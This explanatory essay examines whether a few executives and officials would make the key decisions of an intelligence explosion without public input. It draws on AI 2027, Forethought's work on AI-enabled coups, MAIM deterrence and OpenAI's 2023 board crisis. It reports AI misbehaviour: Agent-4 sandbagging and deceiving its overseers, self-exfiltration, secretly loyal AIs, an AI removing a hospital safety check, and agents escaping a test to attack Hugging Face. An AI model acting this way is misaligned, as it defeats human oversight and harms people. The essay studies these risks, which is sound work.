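# Will a handful of insiders make the key decisions of an intelligence explosion without public input?

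## How AI 2027 has a small committee decide

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress speeds itself up. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the transition from AI that matches skilled people to AI far beyond them. A fast takeoff lasts months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. A takeoff ends in superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

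During an intelligence explosion, someone would have to make decisions such as whether to keep using a model that behaves suspiciously, whose orders it should obey and how much to tell everyone else. Those decisions would most likely fall to insiders, the executives, senior researchers and officials who have access to the most capable models and a say over their use. Many of them work for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Insiders could end up deciding alone because events could move too fast for legislatures, courts and elections, which work on schedules of months and years. Secrecy could also keep others out, because the important research would rely on internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release.

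Here, a decision has public input if outsiders know of it in time, can reach the people deciding, and can change or stop it. A decision may meet only some of these conditions. For example, a newspaper may report a plan that its readers cannot influence, and senators may question an executive but lack the votes or the time to stop him.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, is the fullest attempt to imagine such decisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it develops a series of AI models from Agent-1 to Agent-5, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI with goals its makers never intended kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, some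 humans keep control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a forecast, not a recommendation. They think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they reject many of the decisions in both branches, and their research group, the AI Futures Project, published its own plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. They also weren't confident about the year in the title. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). Their dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

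In a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode 50), Lifland said the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large questions, including government involvement, and then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. So the serious claim is that a mixed group of executives and officials ends up in charge, while the committee's headcounts and vote tallies are illustrative.

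### Who knows what, month by month

OpenBrain begins refining Agent-2 in January 2027. The model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and the safety team finds that it might be able to copy itself to other servers and survive there if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for keeping the model in-house, and continues to use it to speed up research. Safety researchers had for years considered automated AI research the most worrying capability, and the company uses that capability as grounds for telling the public nothing.

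In AI 2027, about 250 people know what the AI model Agent-2 can do. Two hundred of them work at the company that built it, including ten executives and ten people who work on alignment, the effort to make a model's goals match what its developers intend. The other fifty are officials, mostly from the White House and the defense, energy and cybersecurity agencies. Several of the 250 are spying for China, so the Chinese government knows more about Agent-2 than Congress does.

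In February the company briefs the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, because the executive branch is basically the only actor that could still stop it and might be displeased to find out some other way. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop it.

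By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, a superhuman coder, in a briefing. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but only external release counts as deployment. Agent-3 stays inside the company, so the institute isn't told about it. The Defense Department contract now requires security clearances, which leads the company to sideline or fire staff with AI safety sympathies for fear that they might blow the whistle.

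OpenBrain appears more open in July, when it announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model than Agent-3. Outside evaluators have had the new model for a week. Rival companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because it already has the President's backing. Sixty percent of Americans disapprove of the company, but the public debate is about a model weaker than the one doing OpenBrain's research. In August, America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3, just before it becomes obsolete. By September, OpenBrain's research has produced Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

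Agent-4 also shows signs of working against its makers. When its overseers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that the original was holding back. The safety team writes a memo arguing for shelving Agent-4, but company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. Congress and the public learn that Agent-4 exists only when somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress then issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

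Outsiders can now at least summon the decision-makers and protest to them. But for the previous nine months the public knew too little to object to anything specific, and it learned more only because one insider spoke out.

### The Oversight Committee

The White House responds by amending the contract the government has had with OpenBrain since 2026. The amendment, made without legislation, creates the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials that controls the project from then on. The President's staff consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back off after intense protests by employees, who are one of the few groups below the top leadership to get what they want.

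Ten people then vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers tell them that years of progress are passing in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a model that may be deceiving it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, two members switch sides, so it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humanity survives.

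Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the committee's vote to slow down to immense public pressure as well as to the members' own fears. Yet the same leak and outcry precede the vote to continue, so public pressure can sway the committee without binding it. In the race ending, China offers large concessions that November in return for a pause. Most Americans favor negotiating, but the President takes the company's advice and presses on. The AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario also points out that the executives and defense officials making the choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

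Slowing down delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but had trouble making the geopolitics realistic.

The slowdown ending does make the committee larger and more formal. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders go along in return for a place in the new structure. The committee now has ten to twenty members, including the President, split about evenly between technology executives and government officials. The result is partway between a private company and the government-run project that some other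 forecasters expect.

The committee exercises control mainly through the model specification, the written rules and goals that a developer trains a model to follow, including whose orders it obeys. The full committee must approve any change to the specification. An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any single leader. Under the specification, the AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can all read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, so that nobody gets superintelligent help in plotting against a colleague.

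These checks protect the committee members from each other, but the arrangement doesn't let a judge, a legislator or a reporter read the logs.

At the time of the 2028 election, the committee has a model, Safer-3, that could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The members do not all support the same candidate, and they settle on equal access for both major parties. Some agree to this on principle, and others because a colleague might go to the press. They also expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee picked the winner. This is the scenario's clearest case of outsiders restraining the insiders, and the restraint comes from the insiders' fears rather than from any formal power.

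Voters see only part of what they are voting on. Superintelligence exists in April, and the President announces it in May. The version released to the public has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. In September the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, replies that Congress would be much too slow and alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. He wins easily. An election is the strongest tool outsiders have for changing a decision, and in this one they can vote for a candidate who wants to change who controls the AI, but the administration has controlled most of what they know about the choice.

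Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think the arrangement can last. They expect people to eventually realize how much power the committee holds and demand it back. The members would then have to give it up or use the AIs to subvert democracy.

In the hopeful version, committee members who want power widely shared alert the press or Congress to a plot. The divided committee cannot put the AIs fully behind one side, so Congress regains real influence, and control might then spread to the public. In the other version, ambitious members purge or buy off those who object. Some may fear that a more open system would expose old crimes. Superintelligent AIs could advise them on a plan with little risk of failure, perhaps one that keeps elections going while the AIs shape what voters want. AI 2027 calls both futures plausible and gives no odds for either. It says the matter would probably be settled in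 2028, and that the members would know the result but outsiders might not. The AI Futures Project's summary more bluntly labels this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover."

### How such a group could keep power

A small group that seizes a state normally struggles to hold it, because it needs soldiers, civil servants and workers who can go on strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could remove that need.

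Most simply, an institution could replace its people with AI systems loyal to whoever runs it. This can happen without anyone plotting it. Forethought describes a hypothetical company that builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management argues that these would hurt productivity. The company ends up with a workforce that will carry out unethical orders as long as they are lawful.

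A chief executive could, for example, order the obedient AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually AIs with this hidden loyalty would be running military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents," models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them, as a proof of concept.

A few people might also keep exclusive access to the best models on grounds of security or productivity, and they alone would then have superhuman help with strategy, hacking and weapons design. They might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. The committee in *AI 2027* takes precautions against secret loyalties, but it has exclusive access by design.

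Forethought wants developers to write rules against assisting coups into their model specifications, audit models for secret loyalties, secure their systems even against their own senior executives, and share capabilities with several independent parties. It wants governments to require all this, build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI projects into one unless necessary to reduce other risks.

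A leader bent on taking power could strip these protections away first. Forethought accepts this risk but replies that no one person can remove some of them, such as government oversight or terms of service with technical enforcement, and that others become harder to drop once they work efficiently and people understand the case for them. It adds that a leader may never contemplate a coup unless a clear opportunity arises. This argument is fairly persuasive for a company that faces a separate government. It is much weaker for the Oversight Committee, where the chief executives and the President decide together and the government's oversight of the company has become part of the company's management. Any outside check would have to come from Congress or the courts, which the scenario describes as too slow.

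### How much time outsiders would have

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought in March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if AI takes over research, it could pack a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while human institutions still deliberate at their usual pace. If events moved ten times faster, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would become about thirty-one hours. Decisions about new weapons or the legal standing of digital minds, which would otherwise have come decades apart, would arrive almost together, and many would be hard to reverse.

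MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can be left to superintelligent advisers, but not all, because some choices come before the good advice does and others determine who will control the adviser. They therefore want work to start early on preventing extreme concentrations of power, on rules for resources in space and for digital minds, and on getting useful AI tools to decision-makers. *AI 2027* shows what happens without this preparation. In March 2028 the committee faces the question of whether the model specification should serve the interests of all humans or just Americans, and mostly tries to avoid answering.

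The scenario's figures allow a rougher but more concrete estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues use an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. The table assumes that Congress could pass an AI law in six months, which would be quick. It shows how much ordinary algorithmic progress would happen in that time if the multiplier stayed where it was when the bill was introduced.

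| Month in *AI 2027* | Multiplier | Ordinary algorithmic progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 12.5 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25 years |

The larger numbers are probably too high, for two reasons the authors give. First, research runs into diminishing returns. If ordinary science would exhaust the available improvements in five to ten years, AI working at a multiplier of 50 would exhaust them in 37 to 73 days, and the rest of the six months would add little. Second, algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. Even so, a bill introduced in June 2027 would pass in December, the month superintelligence arrives in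 the race ending.

All of this depends on how long takeoff lasts. In the race ending it takes nine months, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. Kokotajlo and colleagues think events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower. At the fastest speed, takeoff would last less than eight weeks, too short for any legislature to affect the outcome. Lifland and colleagues now consider very fast takeoffs less likely than they did, because a company has to train models again before it can benefit from better algorithms. At the slowest speed, takeoff would last 45 months, from March 2027 to December 2030, and the United States would hold a presidential election and a midterm in that time.

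But outsiders could not use most of those 45 months, because they would not yet know there was anything to stop. The leak in *AI 2027* comes seven months into the nine-month takeoff, leaving two months. A leak at the same point in a takeoff five times slower would leave ten months, enough for Congress to pass one bill that takes six months.

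## Arguments that governments or rival developers would limit the insiders

Congress can act in much less than six months when a threat frightens it enough. In the weeks before Covid-19 shut the country down in March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), expects Washington to treat AI the same way, ignoring it for years and then taking it over almost at once.

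### A government project

Aschenbrenner sets out this forecast in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies would convince officials that superintelligence is a military matter. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The companies might stay private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

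He thinks the government will step in because a startup can't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that amount to a copy of the model), and because competition would push it to race through the dangerous period. Another reason is that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, without needing the cooperation of employees whose work AI already does. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer, and notes that a congressional advisory commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence.

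In Aschenbrenner's version, officials in a chain of command under the President eventually make the decisions. He trusts them more than executives because courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries.

The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's own historical model, is the best argument against his view. Congress as a whole did not know about it, and neither did the Vice President. Aschenbrenner concedes this in a footnote, says the country probably shouldn't repeat it, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. But he also describes a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders must decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months. The Senate could confirm the person making that decision and learn of the decision only afterwards, which would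 leave the government in control without much democratic oversight. Some of the checks he relies on also require people who can refuse orders, and Forethought warns that obedient AI systems could replace those people.

He could fairly reply that a President who answers to courts and voters is still safer than a chief executive who answers to neither. A stronger safeguard would give Congress a veto. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that legislators cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, but that it is also unwise to rely on the executive's good faith. It proposes requiring the executive branch to get congressional approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk settings. That would let elected outsiders stop some decisions, but many of the choices in a takeoff concern research that comes before any deployment.

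### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments might restrain the insiders too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat even nuclear-armed rivals, so those rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait to see how the state behaved. The sabotage could range from covertly corrupting training runs to physically attacking data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, MAIM relies on the threat to wreck a project before it succeeds.

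Deterrence would be aimed mainly at fully autonomous AI research, so rivals would have to be able to see it happening. Data centers are large and hot, and spies can follow chip purchases and the work of prominent scientists. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that these signs are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that owed much of its low cost to better algorithms, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A government could miss a more important advance of this kind and act too late, or it could mistake a national cloud computing program for a superintelligence project and attack it needlessly. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could set a determined program back far enough.

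Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that in most projections, autonomous research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to interfere. A threat can also work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Even a country that pressed on would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down.

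This reply is reasonable for a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, which lasts nine months and has Chinese spies inside the leading company from early on, but it is weak if autonomous research takes only days or weeks, as another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might.

MAIM also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that sabotage can deter only if security is good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for rival states to monitor and damage projects. Aschenbrenner wants a government project in order to shut those states out. If it did, rivals would be less able to restrain the project and would have more reason to panic about it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden projects in ways that look like drastic escalation, and they hope that agreed inspections will eventually supplement spying. They expect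 MAIM to gain some years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects any such regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

Under MAIM, the heads of government and intelligence chiefs of a few countries would limit what the insiders could do. Ordinary citizens of those countries would gain little, since they would often know less than foreign spies and could not direct the sabotage. Inspections might help citizens if governments published the results.

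### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there will be a sudden moment for anyone to seize. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. It distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law review blog Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as large numbers of law firms take up the tool. In fields where mistakes have serious consequences, diffusion can lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulations have to change first.

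If they are right, thousands of regulators, judges, employers and customers, rather than a small group, make the key decisions separately, and most can refuse a product or send it back.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some efforts to prevent catastrophe would create the concentration of power that people fear. Nonproliferation policies, such as licensing developers or banning the release of model weights, are meant to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. They argue that these policies would be hard to enforce, reduce competition and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning better defenses against attacks and accidents, whatever their source.

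Their follow-up essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), responds to a critic who thinks AI's emergent capabilities justify restricting what companies release. Stephen Downes, an education researcher who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three objections to extraordinary interventions: they restrict activity because of anticipated harms, they limit the liberty of people not directly responsible, and they bypass normal processes of governance. The third objection fits *AI 2027* well, because fear of a takeoff leads its President to use emergency powers to merge the AI companies under a committee, which leaves the decisions to a few people.

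Ordinary regulators play little part in *AI 2027*. Assad Ramzan Ali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator thinks they have more usable tools than people assume. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, he recommends splitting AI into its components and applying the rules that already work for concentrated industries. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and governments could break up their businesses or require them to serve all customers on equal terms. States and Congress regulated railroad prices when railroads carried 90 percent of coal. Such rules would cover the computing power that a takeoff depends on, but they would take effect slowly, and they concern who may buy computing power more than what a developer does with it internally.

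The same problem affects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, but the company that trained it can use it for AI research the same day. Another essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, adds that gradual effects in the early years would not prove that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow diffusion would still matter once a company has superintelligence, because the company would need factories, trials and willing buyers to turn good designs into power. But slow diffusion does much less to give outsiders time to influence the research itself, because that time depends mostly on how fast research moves inside the companies.

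### How fast AI research was moving in late 2026

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

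Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International covered in November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true if each improvement takes more work than the last, because AI could then do a growing share of the work while the pace stays the same. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it compares progress over time.

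*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, gives the other side more support. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They also recruited 24 human experts, and Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and another year at the same rate would multiply it by sixteen.

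This matters because computing power is scarce, and researchers often say that human judgment about which experiments to run will be one of the last things AI replaces. Eight tasks are still a small sample of what a research company does. It seems likely that the premise of slow progress held at Google DeepMind as late as October, but that one of the main reasons to expect it to keep holding had weakened. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that by November some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

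Outsiders might also misread the signs. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automated research could greatly accelerate AI while most of the public and policymakers fail to notice, especially early on. Commentators would then dismiss the promised explosion as hype. Institutions might have years to act but believe throughout that nothing unusual was happening.

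### Rivals with defenses of their own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the technology forecast in *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but questions the scenario's balance of power. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argues that a world that can do this can also protect itself much better than today's.

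Buterin estimates how well defenses could contain the engineered plague that kills almost everyone in the race ending. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection and quarantine by three, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of eighteen, so a patient who would otherwise infect fifteen others would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. He does not expect humans to win comfortably, but he thinks a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

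This works only under three conditions. The leading AI must not control every local police force and security system, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. To meet them, Buterin would spread several things widely:

- sensors, air filters and other physical protections;
- tools that find and fix software bugs before attackers can use them;
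- AI that runs on a person's own device and works for that person, so that a persuasive superintelligence faces a nearly equal adviser;
- openly available models and public AI projects, so that no single developer gets far ahead.

He would also slow down the most advanced AI, preferably through a treaty on hardware. He does not think open release justifies speeding up frontier capabilities.

Kokotajlo replied to him in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that a friendly AI company could deploy countermeasures in time, but he expects power to have consolidated before one gets the chance, and he thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of each other, but making an AI safe might itself delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that a six-month delay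 seems tolerable, since both new physical infrastructure and an AI takeover would take years.

Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a lead matters more if the growth rate is rising. If two AIs both double in power every year and one is six months ahead, it will always be about 1.4 times as powerful as the other. If their growth speeds up, that ratio rises. Under the multipliers in *AI 2027*, a one-month lead is worth three months of ordinary algorithmic progress in January 2027 and more than four years by September, before allowing for diminishing returns. Buterin's balance of power is therefore most stable in slow takeoffs, where outsiders already have more time.

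Buterin is mainly writing about a hostile AI, but his defenses would also make a small group of humans easier to resist. They would not give the public a way to learn what such a group was planning, or a vote on it. Kokotajlo raised that problem in the same discussion, doubting that outside experts could get OpenAI to adopt reforms to stop a few executives and the President from becoming a "junta or Oversight Committee." Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Hadshar, replied that a few nonprofits would have little effect. He said that the government and an overwhelming majority of civil society acting together would have a substantial one, and Kokotajlo conceded the point.

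### Three companies a month apart

*AI 2027* gives one company, OpenBrain, a large lead over its American rivals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind.

Competition makes information public much earlier. The companies need revenue, so in May and June 2027 they sell agents that can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. People protest in several states. Congress passes a bill that requires developers to give the Energy Department their model weights for national security tests and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the public and the government are ready to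 respond. The President has OpenBrain's and Elaris's models test each other. The government publishes a redacted report, and the President orders Agent-4 shut down.

But by November China seems to be pulling ahead, and the President uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. A new Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees takes over every decision important to national security. Close allies later get limited votes on the committee. The White House then accepts a deal among the three leading AIs that gives two hostile ones three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth, and only the highest levels of government know about the deal. So competition among several developers allows the public to learn about AI and Congress to act on it, but a few people still make the largest decision in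 the story.

The variant is only modest evidence that competition leads to a better response, because its author, Steven, also assumed that aligning AI is slightly easier and that the government is somewhat more competent. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. One reader thought the scenario gave both the public and the government too much credit, and cited polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue.

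### When those in power no longer need people

These arguments mostly concern whether anyone could restrain the insiders during a takeoff. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), ask why powerful people would keep listening to everyone else afterwards. Governments and companies now depend on ordinary people for work, taxes and military service, which gives them a selfish reason to pay for schools and roads and to respond to protests. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work.

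Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse" in some oil states. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs few workers and little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or give them a say. It can also use the oil money to buy off or suppress opponents. In Drago and Laine's version, data centers replace the oil wells. Each government and company follows its incentives and invests less in people, without anyone having to plan a coup.

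Norway is a counterexample to the resource curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it used the money for public services and a national fund. Political scientists also dispute how general the curse is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals generally made them more autocratic. The right to vote does not depend on having a job, and an established democracy could tax AI companies as Norway taxes oil companies.

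Still, Norway is less reassuring than it seems, because oil replaced a source of revenue there but the country still needed teachers, soldiers and factory workers. AI could replace many of those workers too, leaving voters with legal rights but fewer ways to make a government respect them. Drago and Laine therefore want to spread AI that makes people more useful and to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have bargaining power.

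In a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, workers and voters would still have much of their power after the main decisions had been made. In that scenario, OpenBrain's employees can still save their chief executive's job by protesting. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions would have decades to respond, but workers and voters would probably have the most leverage in the early years, when using it would seem least urgent.

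## Who decided in practice, from the 2023 OpenAI board crisis to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees overruled the company's board of directors and saved their chief executive's job. OpenBrain's employees also save their chief executive's job in *AI 2027*.

### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company. Its directors had a duty to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, and no comparable duty to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

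On November 17, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher. Their public statement accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

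The board's decision to fire Altman lasted five days. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Many of the signers had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman came back, and of the directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

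The reasons for Altman's removal came out slowly. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's review. According to the summary, the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and Altman's conduct had not required it. Toner said on a podcast that May that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it as a disappearing message because he was afraid it would leak. Most of the evidence in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

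The directors probably lost because of that secrecy, since they asked employees to accept a drastic decision without showing them the evidence. The public learned of the dismissal the same day but waited months or years for the reasons, and had no way to affect the result. Employees and investors could affect it because the company could not run without them. Employees would have much less power at a company where AI did most of the research.

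State officials had more success with OpenAI later. In December 2024, the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Charities, former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected and have legal authority over charities, took up the matter. In May 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and both officials attached conditions to the restructuring that followed in October. This decision had public input in the full sense, because outsiders knew of it months ahead, could reach officials with power over it, and got it changed. But the decision was about corporate structure, and the company could wait ten months for an answer.

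### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No executive ordered this. People decided only whether to keep the test running and, afterwards, how much others could find out.

Most of the dates below come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios reported the June alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

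| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation. |
| July 8–13 | The agents carry out the main part of the attack. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has been attacked. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. |
| July 19–20 | A second internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
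| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports. |

So a few employees on call made the decision that mattered most, nineteen days before anyone outside heard of the problem. The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its later timeline dates that discovery to three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

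One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a law requiring tests before public release would not have covered it. Similarly, Britain's AI institute in *AI 2027* has no right to be told about Agent-3.

Outsiders then demanded details, including Toner, who had left OpenAI's board almost three years earlier. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported these demands, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline. Later that month the company announced an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

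OpenAI asked the investigators, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, to look only at July 7 to 13. They worked at its offices for six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved too limited. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent.

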